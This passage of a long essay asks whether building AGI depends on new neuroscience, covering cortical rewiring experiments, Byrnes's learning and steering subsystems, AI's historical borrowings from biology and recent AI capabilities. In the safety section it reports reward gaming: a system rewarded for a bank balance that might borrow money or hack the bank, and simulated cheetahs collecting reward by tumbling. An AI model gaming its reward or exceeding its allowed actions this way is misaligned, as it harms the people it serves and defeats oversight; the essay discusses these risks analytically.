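The group later trained ferrets to respond in one way to sounds and in another to lights. When a light appeared where only the rewired pathway could detect it, the ferrets responded to it as a light. They could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones through that pathway, though their vision was less sharp than normal. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets largely stopped detecting the lights.

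In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) argue that people have read too much into the ferret results. Detecting a light is a simple task, and it doesn't show that the ferrets used their new angle-sensitive cells. The auditory cortex may just have applied a computation it already had to an unfamiliar input. The original investigators suggested much the same, writing that primary sensory areas might perform "certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality". This counts against the idea that cortex can take on any job, but it would help a builder, who has one fewer computation to discover if hearing and vision already share one.

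In 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues reported that magnetic pulses over the visual cortex caused people blind from early life to make mistakes in reading Braille. Damage to the visual cortex also impairs Braille reading, as *Massive cortical reorganization in sighted Braille readers* notes, so the area must contribute to the task. But *Rapid and Reversible Recruitment of Early Visual Cortex for Touch* describes the same kind of disruption in sighted volunteers who had worn blindfolds for only five days. The effect disappeared once the blindfolds came off. *How learning to read Braille in visual and tactile domains* found increased activity in a visual area within a week of sighted adults starting to learn Braille. That is very little time for new long-distance connections to grow, so touch signals were probably already reaching the visual cortex, which could make use of them.

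Some functions don't move to another part of the cortex when their own area is destroyed. In mice, each whisker has its own patch of cortex. Makin and Krakauer report that after a stroke destroyed one of these patches, no nearby cells began responding to its whisker, although cells that already responded to it could respond more strongly. In humans, according to Zador, people who lose an area of cortex involved in recognising faces have trouble with faces for the rest of their lives, which would be odd if any other piece of cortex could learn to do the same job.

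Areas of the cortex also differ visibly. Some have three layers and others six or more, and a 2016 map divides the cortex into 180 areas. Byrnes regards these differences as different settings of one learning algorithm. He points out that three-layer cortex shades gradually into six-layer cortex and works at every stage in between, which would be hard to arrange if the two ran unrelated programs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, can also learn to produce images, music or robot movements, given different training data.

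Overall, the evidence suggests a family of similar algorithms arranged according to a fairly detailed plan. Makin and Krakauer's cases show that the plan matters to an animal. A builder might need parts of it too, but anatomists have already published much of it. Byrnes expects AI researchers to look it up.

### Copying the function and ignoring the mechanism

Byrnes argued in 2020 that a programmer can reproduce the crab's stomach rhythm without knowing how the circuit works. He extends the argument to any useful circuit in the brain, however strange its mechanism, and it doesn't depend on uniformity. *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* also uses the example of an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson designed in 1996 by simulated evolution, which could tell two tones apart with just 37 logic gates. The circuit depended on electrical side effects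 between components, and it behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. Explaining it would be a research project, but any competent engineer can build a different circuit that distinguishes the tones.

The argument depends on somebody knowing what the circuit is for. If part of the cortex does a job that nobody has noticed, no programmer will think to write code for it. Builders would probably find out eventually, because their machine would keep failing at something that people can do. They wouldn't need to study brain tissue to notice the failure, but they might still not know how to fix it.

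I doubt that unnoticed functions are the biggest difficulty, since a function can be perfectly familiar and still hard to program.

The hippocampus helps people keep new facts, but a programmer could know this without knowing how to add facts to a network without damaging the old ones. A rhythm is unusually easy to program because describing it is almost the same as writing the code. In Marr's terms, Byrnes shows that a builder can skip the implementation level but still needs an algorithm, from the brain or somewhere else. Byrnes accepts that the cortex uses some techniques nobody understands yet.

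Inborn drives could also defeat the argument if they serve no simple purpose. Byrnes imagines an instinct that helped our ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in 499 others. Evolution would keep it because it helped on balance, but its purpose would have no simple description for builders to program. For the same reason, he expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to understand than the whole nervous system of a microscopic worm. Any detail of the worm might matter in some rare situation, whereas builders of AGI know which abilities they want.

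### Learning and steering

Byrnes expects a tidy account of the brain's learning subsystem but not of its steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and consists mainly of the cortex, the striatum (a region beneath the cortex that helps select actions) and the cerebellum. He thinks these parts learn from scratch, meaning that their output is useless to the animal until experience shapes it. The steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth. As *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* explains, it runs reflexes and sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. People and squirrels may have broadly similar learning algorithms, but a squirrel's brainstem rewards it for burying nuts.

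A system that learns from scratch can still have inborn features. Byrnes expects the cortex to have inborn learning rules, large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each area learns. He can also account for many of Zador's examples of instinct by placing them in the steering subsystem. Mice flee from a dark shape expanding overhead, which could be a bird of prey, and Byrnes attributes this to a circuit in the brainstem, which has its own visual processing. He argues that the genome couldn't attach the reflex to the visual cortex because it is unpredictable which cortical cells will learn to recognise the shape.

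Part of his evidence is that the genome is too small to specify the connections of each of the cerebellum's granule cells, which number about 50 billion and make up more than half the neurons in the brain. Genetically identical fruit flies also differ in the wiring of a comparable structure. If the fine wiring is random, whatever receives its signals has to learn what they mean.

Studies of newborns are harder to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether babies imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue. Byrnes says his confidence rests mostly on how many other facts the theory has helped him explain, which is difficult for anyone else to weigh. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker would probably reject the theory, though Adam Marblestone, in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, calls it "a remarkable synthesis".

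Byrnes uses the division to estimate how long brain-like AGI might take.

| Task | What builders would have to work out | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer the learning subsystem well enough for AGI | Learning rules, main connections and settings | Possibly within 5 or 20 years, possibly 100 |
| Reverse-engineer as much of the steering subsystem as AGI needs | Probably curiosity, attention to people and language, and some training signals | Possibly a couple of tries by a competent researcher, possibly very hard |
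| Turn the algorithm into a working AGI | Faster code, fixes and training runs | Probably a couple of years |

In the January 2026 revision he added an overall forecast that superintelligent brain-like AGI would arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he wouldn't rule out an earlier or later date. In 2020 he had guessed a few decades.

He didn't calculate these numbers, but he has reasons for thinking the learning subsystem is manageable. People invented quantum mechanics, which is nothing like any problem their ancestors faced. A huge collection of special-purpose tricks probably couldn't have done that, but a learning algorithm built on general principles might, such as that patterns recur and that things consist of other things. Some of the brain's complexity also seems to be optional, since people born without a cerebellum can live independently and hold down jobs. These reasons make it hard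 to be confident that the work will take centuries. They give weaker support to an estimate of 5 to 25 years, because a simple algorithm can still take a long time to find.

### Inborn drives and safety

The estimate for the steering subsystem is so low because Byrnes leaves most of that subsystem out. He thinks an AGI could do without hunger, disgust, fear of spiders, and the social instincts behind guilt, loyalty and sympathy. He points to high-functioning sociopaths, who seem to lack some social instincts but can master science and carry out elaborate plans. This is good evidence that general intelligence doesn't require a full set of social instincts, but it doesn't show that a mind could develop with none. Byrnes observes that sociopaths are still more interested in manipulating people than toys. An AGI's developers may be able to make up for a missing interest in people by choosing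 what it learns from.

He worries that leaving out the social instincts would be unsafe. Developers will need to reward the system for something, and he expects them to choose whatever is easy to program and gets results, such as increasing a bank balance. That would work well until the system became capable enough to borrow the money or hack the bank. Rewarding kindness is much harder, because in a system that learns from scratch, the concept is somewhere in a mass of unlabelled data, and the programmer doesn't know where.

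Evolution faced the same problem, since the genome can't locate a learned concept either, yet most people care about others. Byrnes wants to know how the hypothalamus and brainstem make them care. He is much less enthusiastic about research into the cortex's learning rules, which he thinks would make AI more powerful but hardly any safer. He would like everyone to stop that work until safety research has caught up.

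Other researchers also look to neuroscience for help with safety, including work outside the study of drives. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) discusses genomic bottlenecks as a way to help networks generalise, and Shuvaev and colleagues have a small result consistent with this idea. They rewarded a simulated cheetah for running fast. Ordinary networks often collected the reward in odd ways, such as tumbling or sliding along upside down, but networks generated from a compressed genome ran normally. The compressed-genome networks also adapted sooner when the researchers increased gravity by half. A simulated cheetah is very different from an AGI, though, and the experiment needed no new measurements of brains.

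Byrnes's proposal requires understanding the circuits behind human kindness if they are to serve as a model. He accepts that there may be safe drives unlike anything in an animal, but nobody has yet found one that would reliably keep an AGI under control. He predicts that developers won't wait for the neuroscience, but will ignore the social instincts until they have AGI running and only then start trying to work out how to build them.

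## What AI has taken from neuroscience so far

Even a builder who needs to know only a little about the brain might depend on neuroscientists to keep supplying that knowledge. One way to check is to look at what AI has already taken from neuroscience, and two position papers rest much of their case on this history. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017), written by four researchers at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Demis Hassabis co-founded, argued that ideas from neuroscience would become "increasingly indispensable" to AI. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023), written by 27 researchers, called for large investments in work that joins the two fields. Samuel Gershman, who studies learning in brains and machines at Harvard, looked at some of the same examples but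 concluded in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024) that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain, while ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as neuroscience. Hassabis and colleagues use the word in its widest sense, which includes psychology. Anyone asking whether AGI must wait for experiments on nervous tissue needs a narrower definition. The useful questions about each borrowing are what biologists found, when and with what instrument, how the finding reached AI, and whether AI would have got there without it. Nobody can answer the last one for certain, but it helps to know whether someone had the same idea without the biology.

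### The artificial neuron

In the early twentieth century, physiologists such as Edgar Adrian recorded from nerves and established that a nerve fibre either fires fully or doesn't fire at all. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts built a mathematical theory on this fact. They treated each neuron as a switch that turns on when enough of its inputs are on. A switch with two inputs computes "and" if it needs both, and "or" if it needs only one. *Understanding Information Processing in Human Brain by Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (2020) quotes their theorem that networks of these switches without loops can express every statement in the logic they used.

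The theorem is a mathematical result, so it holds even though real neurons mostly don't behave like this. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the historian of science Matthew Cobb calls the theory "complete rubbish" as an account of how nervous systems are wired.

McCulloch and Pitts's units couldn't learn. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that synapses grow stronger with use, a rule now called Hebbian learning. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt publicised the perceptron, a machine that adjusted the weight of each connection according to whether its predictions were correct. It learned to predict whether the next hole in a punched card would be on the left or the right. Hebb had no recording of a synapse strengthening with use, and physiologists didn't report a lasting change of that kind until 1973, long after the idea had reached AI.

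Neural networks are the strongest case for AI's debt to biology. Statisticians were already using weighted sums to sort things into classes in the 1930s, so somebody would probably have built a single trainable unit even without neuroscience. It is less obvious that anyone would have thought of connecting thousands of them without the brain as an example.

### Convolutional networks

In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began to publish recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells, which they called simple cells, each responded to light in one small part of the visual field. They later described complex cells, which responded to a pattern even when it moved a little. Kunihiko Fukushima based his 1980 neural network, the neocognitron, on this work. It alternated layers of units that detect features with layers that pool the results. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues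 trained a network of this type, known as a convolutional network, to read handwritten digits. Convolutional networks came to dominate computer vision once computers were faster and image collections were larger.

A convolutional network uses the same detector everywhere in the image. A 5 by 5 pixel detector has 25 weights and fits into 576 positions on a 28 by 28 pixel image. Separate weights for each position would total 14,400, but sharing them keeps the number at 25. Gershman points out that the assumption that one detector suits every position is useful but contradicts what Hubel and Wiesel saw. The cells they studied had receptive fields that varied in shape and ranged from 4 to 10 degrees of the visual field. Some cells responded to one eye and some to both. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel also reported that receptive fields grow larger away from the centre of gaze. Fukushima had borrowed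 the layered plan but ignored this variation.

The layered design had another source. According to Quanta Magazine, the mathematician Oliver Selfridge had already imagined vision as layers of "demons", each screaming to the next layer when it recognised its own feature. AI would probably have reached convolutional networks without the experiments on cats, though perhaps years later.

### Dopamine and the algorithm that came first

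Temporal-difference learning is a method for predicting future reward, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed during the 1980s. A learner gives each situation a value, its estimate of the reward still to come. After every step it calculates an error:

error = reward just received + γ × value of the new situation − value of the old one

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The learner then moves the old value slightly in the direction of the error, so it can learn from each change in its predictions without waiting for the final outcome.

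The method explains a result from animal psychology. Suppose a dog has learned that a bell means food, and an experimenter starts switching on a light before the bell. The dog comes to respond to the light, even if no food comes in these trials. According to the method, the expected reward rises from zero when the bell sounds, and this positive error raises the value of the light.

Sutton and Barto knew this psychology well, and Hassabis and colleagues call temporal-difference learning "inextricably intertwined" with research on conditioning. Gershman tests this claim by comparing Sutton and Barto's 1981 paper on conditioning with their 1990 chapter. Both drew on largely the same experiments, but only the chapter used temporal-difference learning, which the pair had developed in between by thinking about the engineering problem. If the animal data had been enough to suggest the method, they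 should have had it in 1981.

The brain recordings came later still, from Wolfram Schultz's work on dopamine neurons in monkeys. At first the cells fired when the animal received juice, but once it had learned that a signal predicted the juice, they fired at the signal instead. If the juice did not arrive, their firing dropped at the moment it was due. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague explained the pattern as a temporal-difference error. By then a program trained with temporal-difference learning was already playing backgammon at an expert level.

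This makes it hard to accept Zador and colleagues' claim that insights into neural activity, as well as behaviour, directly inspired reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that learns from rewards. Hassabis and colleagues use the dopamine result differently, arguing that finding an algorithm in the brain is good evidence that it belongs in a general intelligence, and so can help engineers decide where to put their effort. That could save a great deal of time, but only if engineers already have the algorithm.

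### Replay, and one recent finding

In 2015 DeepMind's deep Q-network learned to play Atari games from the pixels and the score. Successive moments in a game are very similar, and a network that learns from them in order becomes unstable. The researchers therefore stored past moments and trained the network on random samples of them, a technique called experience replay.

Hassabis and colleagues write that theories of memory "directly inspired" experience replay. They cite a 1995 theory that the hippocampus records an event at once, then replays it during rest and sleep so that the cortex can absorb it gradually. Researchers recording from rats' brains with electrodes had seen patterns of activity from a task recur afterwards. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had already described experience replay, under that name, in 1992. The 1995 theory also drew partly on AI, because it was meant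 to explain how brains avoid a known fault of artificial networks, which tend to forget one task as they learn the next.

The best example of AI borrowing a discovery made with modern instruments concerns the same fault. Two-photon microscopes let researchers watch single synapses in a living animal. Between 2009 and 2015, researchers using them found that learning enlarges some of the tiny spines on which synapses sit, and that the enlargement can last for months while the animal learns other things. When researchers reversed the enlargement with light, the animals forgot the task they had learned.

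Hassabis and colleagues say that these findings inspired elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind published in 2017, only a few years later. After a network learns one task, the method pulls each weight back towards its old value, like a spring. The penalty for moving a weight is proportional to the weight's importance for the old task times the square of the distance moved. But the method's inventors could also derive this penalty from Bayesian statistics, by treating what the network had learned before as prior knowledge. The method hasn't solved the problem, as GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage showed.

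### Attention in brains and in transformers

People don't examine every part of a scene at once. Psychologists showed this with reaction times, and physiologists studied it with electrodes in monkeys, well before AI researchers borrowed the idea to build networks that process an image as a series of glimpses and select where to look next. One such network, from 2014, could ignore irrelevant objects in a cluttered picture. Today's language models don't process their input as a series of glimpses.

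Large language models use the transformer, a design Google researchers introduced in 2017. For each word, a transformer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with the keys of the other words to score their relevance, then averages their values, giving more weight to words with higher scores. AI researchers call this attention. It grew out of earlier work on machine translation, in which a network looked back over the original sentence while choosing each word of the translation. Zador and colleagues say that biological attention "loosely inspired" such networks.

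*The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay in The Transmitter that was online by January 2025, argues that attention in transformers hardly resembles attention in the brain beyond the name. Cognitive neuroscientists use "attention" for selective processing that depends on expectations or deliberate control. The essay adds that the transformer's calculation would be awkward for neurons because it multiplies one set of activities by another instead of by connection strengths. Before 2017, many researchers expected progress to come from recurrent networks, which have loops like the brain's and read a sentence one word at a time. The error signal in these networks tends to fade or explode as it passes back through many steps. Transformers avoid this by processing all the words together and labelling each with its position.

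Zador largely agrees. In a podcast interview, *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* (Middlebrooks, 2024), he calls transformers "almost a counterexample to the successes of NeuroAI" and attributes their success to how well they suit graphics chips. *Brain-AI convergence*, from June 2026, argues that transformers and the cortex do share some algorithms, including a hierarchical form of attention. If so, engineers found those algorithms without taking them from the brain, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to find other brain algorithms without studying brains.

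### What else drives current models

Backpropagation applies the chain rule from calculus. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *How far is brain-inspired artificial intelligence away from brain?*, describe it as having no prior connection with neurobiology. It replaced Hebbian learning, which ignores how changing a synapse affects the network's final output. Nevertheless, a group of neuroscientists and cognitive scientists was the first to see what backpropagation meant for understanding intelligence, so their training helped AI even though the algorithm did not come from a finding about the brain.

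For years the main biological question was whether brains could use backpropagation. The usual version sends errors back through connections that exactly mirror the forward ones, and brains don't have such wiring. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in a computer experiment that a network can learn with fixed, random return connections instead, which gave neuroscientists a new mechanism to look for.

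Large-scale pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across enormous amounts of text, comes from the study of language and communication. In 1951, Claude Shannon measured how well people could guess the next letter in a text. The method became so productive because researchers discovered, by training models, that larger models, more data and more computing power improve the predictions at a regular rate.

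Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has distant roots in the study of animal learning. A model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, software marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Edward Thorndike described the same principle in the 1890s after watching cats learn to escape from boxes, but he studied their behaviour, not their brains. Some versions don't even use temporal-difference learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, trained its R1 model, released in 2025, by comparing each answer's score with the average for other answers to the same question.

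### The audit

| Technique | Biological finding behind it | How biologists found it | Would AI have got there anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial neuron (1943) | All-or-none impulses, early 20th century | Electrometers and amplifiers on nerves | Probably, but later |
| Convolutional networks (1980–89) | Feature-detecting cells, from 1959 | Electrodes beside single cells | Probably, but later |
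| Temporal-difference learning (1980s) | Conditioning, from about 1900 | Watching behaviour | Very probably |
| Experience replay (1992) | Replay in the hippocampus, 1990s | Electrodes in rats | It did |
| Glimpse networks (2014) | Shifts of visual attention, mostly by the 1980s | Reaction times and electrodes | Probably |
| Elastic weight consolidation (2017) | Lasting changes at synapses, 2009–15 | Two-photon microscopes | Probably, from statistics |
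| Backpropagation, transformers and pretraining | None, or only a loose analogy | None needed | It did |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Learning from reward, 1890s | Watching behaviour | Very probably |

Most of the findings in the table were old by the time AI used them, and biologists had made them with simple instruments or none. Thirty years passed between Hubel and Wiesel's first paper and LeCun's digit reader. If past borrowing is a guide, AI builders are more likely to need a finding that has already been published than one that requires new instruments.

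This history is an uncertain guide to what AGI will need. The sample is small, and every "probably" is a judgement about what would have happened without neuroscience. Engineers may also have solved the problems that needed no biology first, leaving the ones that do. In that case AI could advance for decades without new brain findings and then need one for the last step.

The borrowings can be hard to trace. Dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training to make a network more reliable, has at least three accounts of its origin. Hassabis and colleagues link it to the irregular firing of neurons. The Transmitter's essay links it to synapses that fail to transmit. In a 2014 paper, its inventors compared it to the way sexual reproduction mixes genes.

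### The case for continued dependence

Hassabis and colleagues make much the same argument as DiCarlo about the size of the search, but add that very few of the possible designs are likely to work. They also concede that neuroscience has rarely given AI a complete solution, and has more often supplied questions and first leads. Their paper appeared in July 2017, the month after the transformer was introduced. The transformer has so little biology in it that it probably wouldn't have worked this well if workable designs were as rare as they supposed.

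Zador and colleagues accept that the guidance AI gets from neuroscience is "often based on findings that are decades old". They call this a missed opportunity, because neuroscientists have learned an enormous amount since. The reliance on old findings could equally mean that those were the useful ones. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an earlier version of their paper, notes that NeurIPS, a leading conference that once covered both fields, now deals almost entirely with machine learning. This supports their view, since it suggests that engineers overlook newer findings because they never hear about them.

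The 2022 version also answers the familiar remark that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. It points out that the pioneers of aviation did study birds, and that modern aircraft designers aren't trying to match everything a bird can do, whereas many AI researchers want to match people. This is a fair criticism of the comparison, but it leaves open whether a machine with all of a person's abilities has to get them the same way.

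Zador and colleagues propose an "embodied Turing test" to guide the work. An artificial animal passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from the real animal's, so an artificial beaver would have to build a dam. They argue that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years and abstract thought in very little time, so once machines match animals, the remaining step to human intelligence should be much smaller. AI has developed in almost the opposite order, with language and mathematics far ahead of physical skills such as dam-building.

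Zador told Middlebrooks that ChatGPT surprised him. Until the week he tried it, he had insisted that no language model could be any good without experience of the physical world. He could stump the early version by asking what was wrong with making shoelaces from uncooked spaghetti. GPT-4 answered at length, and he could no longer find a similar question that it failed. This counts against confident claims that AI needs a particular biological ingredient, though it doesn't refute the argument about animals.

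A more recent survey, *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), says that the limits of neuroscience constrain progress on biologically plausible algorithms. It recommends trying out recent discoveries about brain rhythms, inhibitory cells and a newly described form of synaptic change. This constraint is real for anyone trying to imitate biology, but it would matter for AI in general only if other algorithms stopped improving.

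### The parting of the two fields

The Transmitter's essay predicts that AI and neuroscience will keep diverging, as computer science and neuroscience did after 1945. John von Neumann's plan for the modern computer, written that year, cited only McCulloch and Pitts's paper, and the computers that followed owed little to later brain research. Quanta Magazine reported in April 2025 that the brain is "not top of mind" for most computer scientists. In Briefly's *What is the future of intelligence?*, a Google researcher recalls holding the mainstream view of the 2010s that machines would need a new scientific insight, probably one inspired by neuroscience, before they could think.

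Gershman explains the split between AI and neuroscience by arguing that principles aren't obvious from data, so scientists need a theory before they know which details to copy. More recordings wouldn't solve this problem, much as complete access to a chip didn't help Jonas and Kording explain it. Neuroscientists have often taken their theories from other fields, including information theory from engineering and Fourier analysis from mathematics. Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, wants them to look next at ideas from machine learning, such as attention and scaling laws.

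Gershman makes an exception for energy. He suggested to the directors of Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, that they limit its computers to the power a light bulb uses if they really wanted brain-inspired AI, but they didn't take up the suggestion.

DeepMind is an example of this change. It began in 2010 with neuroscience among its founding disciplines, and its neuroscience team chose problems that mattered to both neuroscience and AI, such as continual learning and robotics. Kim Stachenfeld, one of the team's researchers, described much of this in the past tense in a September 2024 interview, *Kim Stachenfeld on the dance between neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (Middlebrooks, 2024). She says that DeepMind's neuroscientists have "largely been pivoting" because larger models, more data and more computing power bring such reliable gains.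 She doesn't think the original programme failed. Some of its results, including networks for simulating physical systems, came from people trained in neuroscience but had little to do with the brain.

DeepMind still works on neuroscience. The writer Ruby Balcombe describes a Neuroscience Lab there, led by Kevin Miller and Zeb Kurth-Nelson, and a theory about how the hippocampus keeps memories separate while finding what they have in common. Some of the company's work now serves biologists rather than AI research. A seminar notice on World Wide describes a simulated fruit fly, made jointly with DeepMind, that walks and flies like a real one.

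## How far AI has come without new brain research

Some people think AGI will need only better algorithms and the scaling that drew DeepMind's neuroscientists to other work. They were saying so before AI could do much, and their oldest argument is about where brains came from.

### Evolution and luck

Natural selection produced human intelligence by keeping variations that worked, without understanding any of them. If a blind search can do that, engineers should be able to as well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this as a common argument that AGI is feasible. The argument has a literal version, in which engineers rerun evolution on computers, and a looser one, in which evolution's success shows only that the problem can't be extremely hard.

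Rerunning evolution would take an absurd amount of computing. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated that roughly 10^25 neurons are alive at any time, about a tenth of them in insects, and imagined fitting a billion years of evolution into one year. The most detailed models of a neuron need about 10^10 operations for each simulated second, so the total is 10^25 × 10^9 × 10^10, or 10^44 operations a second. Much cruder models brought their estimate down to 10^31, but the fastest supercomputer of the time managed only 10^16. A deliberate search could avoid a lot of waste, since natural selection spent much of its effort on things like immune systems. They couldn't tell whether this would save five powers of ten or twenty-five. (Training a neural network is a much better-directed search, because backpropagation works out which way to adjust every weight,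 whereas a mutation is a guess.)

The looser version has a different weakness, which is that our existence can't show that intelligence evolves easily. Even if it evolved on only one in 10^1000 of the planets that have life, everyone who wondered about the matter would live on one of those planets. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, and they disagree about how to correct for it. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers like them exist, which makes easy evolution overwhelmingly likely. The answer depends on what else biologists know about evolution under the Self-Sampling Assumption, which has people reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers.

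Intelligence in other animals is encouraging evidence, because a selection effect guarantees only that intelligence appeared among our own ancestors. Octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately from us, since our last common ancestor with them was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants are also impressively intelligent. Shulman and Bostrom also use the timing of evolution to argue that at most one extremely improbable step has occurred since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. They conclude that selection effects weaken the evolutionary argument, but not severely. They also point out that octopuses, crows and people all inherited nervous systems that evolved only once, so the evolution of early neurons may still have required extraordinary luck.

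Evolution produced intelligence without first understanding it, so such understanding is not strictly necessary, but we can infer little from this about how long engineers will take. If workable designs are as rare as the unlucky hypothesis implies, copying the one known design would look much wiser than searching for another, and DiCarlo's case for measuring real neurons would be stronger.

### Engines and feathers

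Allen and Greaves used bird flight to explain why a builder needs to understand how the parts of a brain work together. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used birds to argue nearly the opposite in his 2021 post *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*. Before the Wright brothers, people watched buzzards glide from horizon to horizon with little idea how they did it. Aircraft fly even though engineers still lack a complete theory of flapping flight.

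Kokotajlo suspected that early aviators had mainly lacked a light enough engine. He had an assistant collect the power and weight of historical engines, and found that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight. He thinks insight and experiment determined who flew first, but the decade in which it happened depended on engines. He suggests that network size and training time may play the same role in AI. More of either wouldn't make a bad design work, but it would make a good one easier to find.

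He also explains why the brain would look very complicated even if there were a simple way to produce intelligence. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and would make birth harder. A childhood ten times longer would make an animal much more likely to die before it reproduced. Natural selection therefore favours intricate shortcuts that a builder with plenty of electricity and data could do without. If he is right, the crab's neuromodulators and the rest of the complexity brake argument are almost no evidence of how hard AGI is to build.

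Anyone who argues that AGI must wait for neuroscience has to show that AGI needs some remarkable feature of the brain, not just that the brain has it. They also have to show that builders won't find that feature soon after they can make models large enough and train them long enough. Kokotajlo thought learning from little data was one of the better candidates for such a feature. He sketched the argument for it but wasn't persuaded.

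As he says, the engine data are only weak evidence about AI, because flight is a single case. He calls for a study of other inventions that have a counterpart in nature. He also gives little reason to think that size and training time are the right variables for intelligence. Intelligence has many parts, so success is harder to recognise than in flight, where anybody could see whether an aeroplane had left the ground. *Brains, planes, blimps, and algorithms* says that the Wright brothers spent a lot of time studying birds, developed simple models of lift, and tested the models in wind tunnels, which supports Zador and colleagues' point about the pioneers of aviation. But a wind tunnel tests wings that people have made, much as a training run tests a network, and the brothers needed no new discoveries about feathers or muscle.

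### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the inventors of temporal-difference learning, made a similar case from the history of AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into machines, which helps for a while, but that general methods using far more computing eventually work better. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Go followed the same course twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

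Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" argues that builders should supply only general methods for learning and searching ("We want AI agents that can discover like we can"). A learning rule from the cortex would qualify if it kept improving with more computing. People sometimes cite the essay as a reason to ignore the brain, which goes further than Sutton did. The methods that lost had human knowledge about chess or speech built into them, and hardly any of it came from neuroscience. The first idea he lists as having survived in computer vision is convolution, which Fukushima's neocognitron took partly from experiments on cats.

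The essay's examples are also all cases where computing succeeded, so they exclude any field that still lacks a breakthrough. In 2019 a sceptic could reasonably have said that open-ended work and original mathematics were different from chess.

### What AI could do by December 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) reports that he found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), from the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it the next day. This is one achievement, not a measured success rate,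 and Alpöge guided the approach. But nobody could have copied the proof, because mathematicians had tried and failed to find one for more than 160 years.

FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, tests AI models on very hard mathematics problems. When its hardest level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Epoch AI had revised the problems in the meantime, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the revisions are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

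Ordinary work is harder to score. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice the figure for GPT-6 Astra.

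DiCarlo's 2018 list of things AI couldn't do included creating mathematics, and Zador's comparison with a four-year-old concerned language and reasoning. AI can no longer be said to need new neuroscience for those abilities. AI companies keep some of their methods secret, so outsiders can't be certain that no recent brain finding went into their models. But the main known ingredients, which are the transformer, pretraining and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, didn't require one.

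Mathematics suits AI unusually well because software can check millions of attempts. The freelance projects are closer to a normal job, and even Fable 5.2 falls short of the professional on most of them. Epoch AI also found, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), that none of six recent models met its standard for employees on any task taken from its own work. None of these tests measures whether a system can keep what it learns over months, learn from as little experience as a person does, or handle physical objects. The case that AGI needs new brain research is stronger for those abilities than for reasoning.

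### Where better algorithms come from

Researchers can measure how much a new idea improves AI by comparing the computing that the old and new methods need to reach the same level of performance. If the old method needs an amount C and the new one needs C/f, the gain is f. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess that better algorithms and data together cut the computing needed for a given capability about tenfold a year. The 80% range is twofold to fiftyfold, and published estimates for pretraining vary even more.

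A tenfold annual gain in efficiency is suspiciously large. At that rate, the language model DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier, even though their designs aren't very different.

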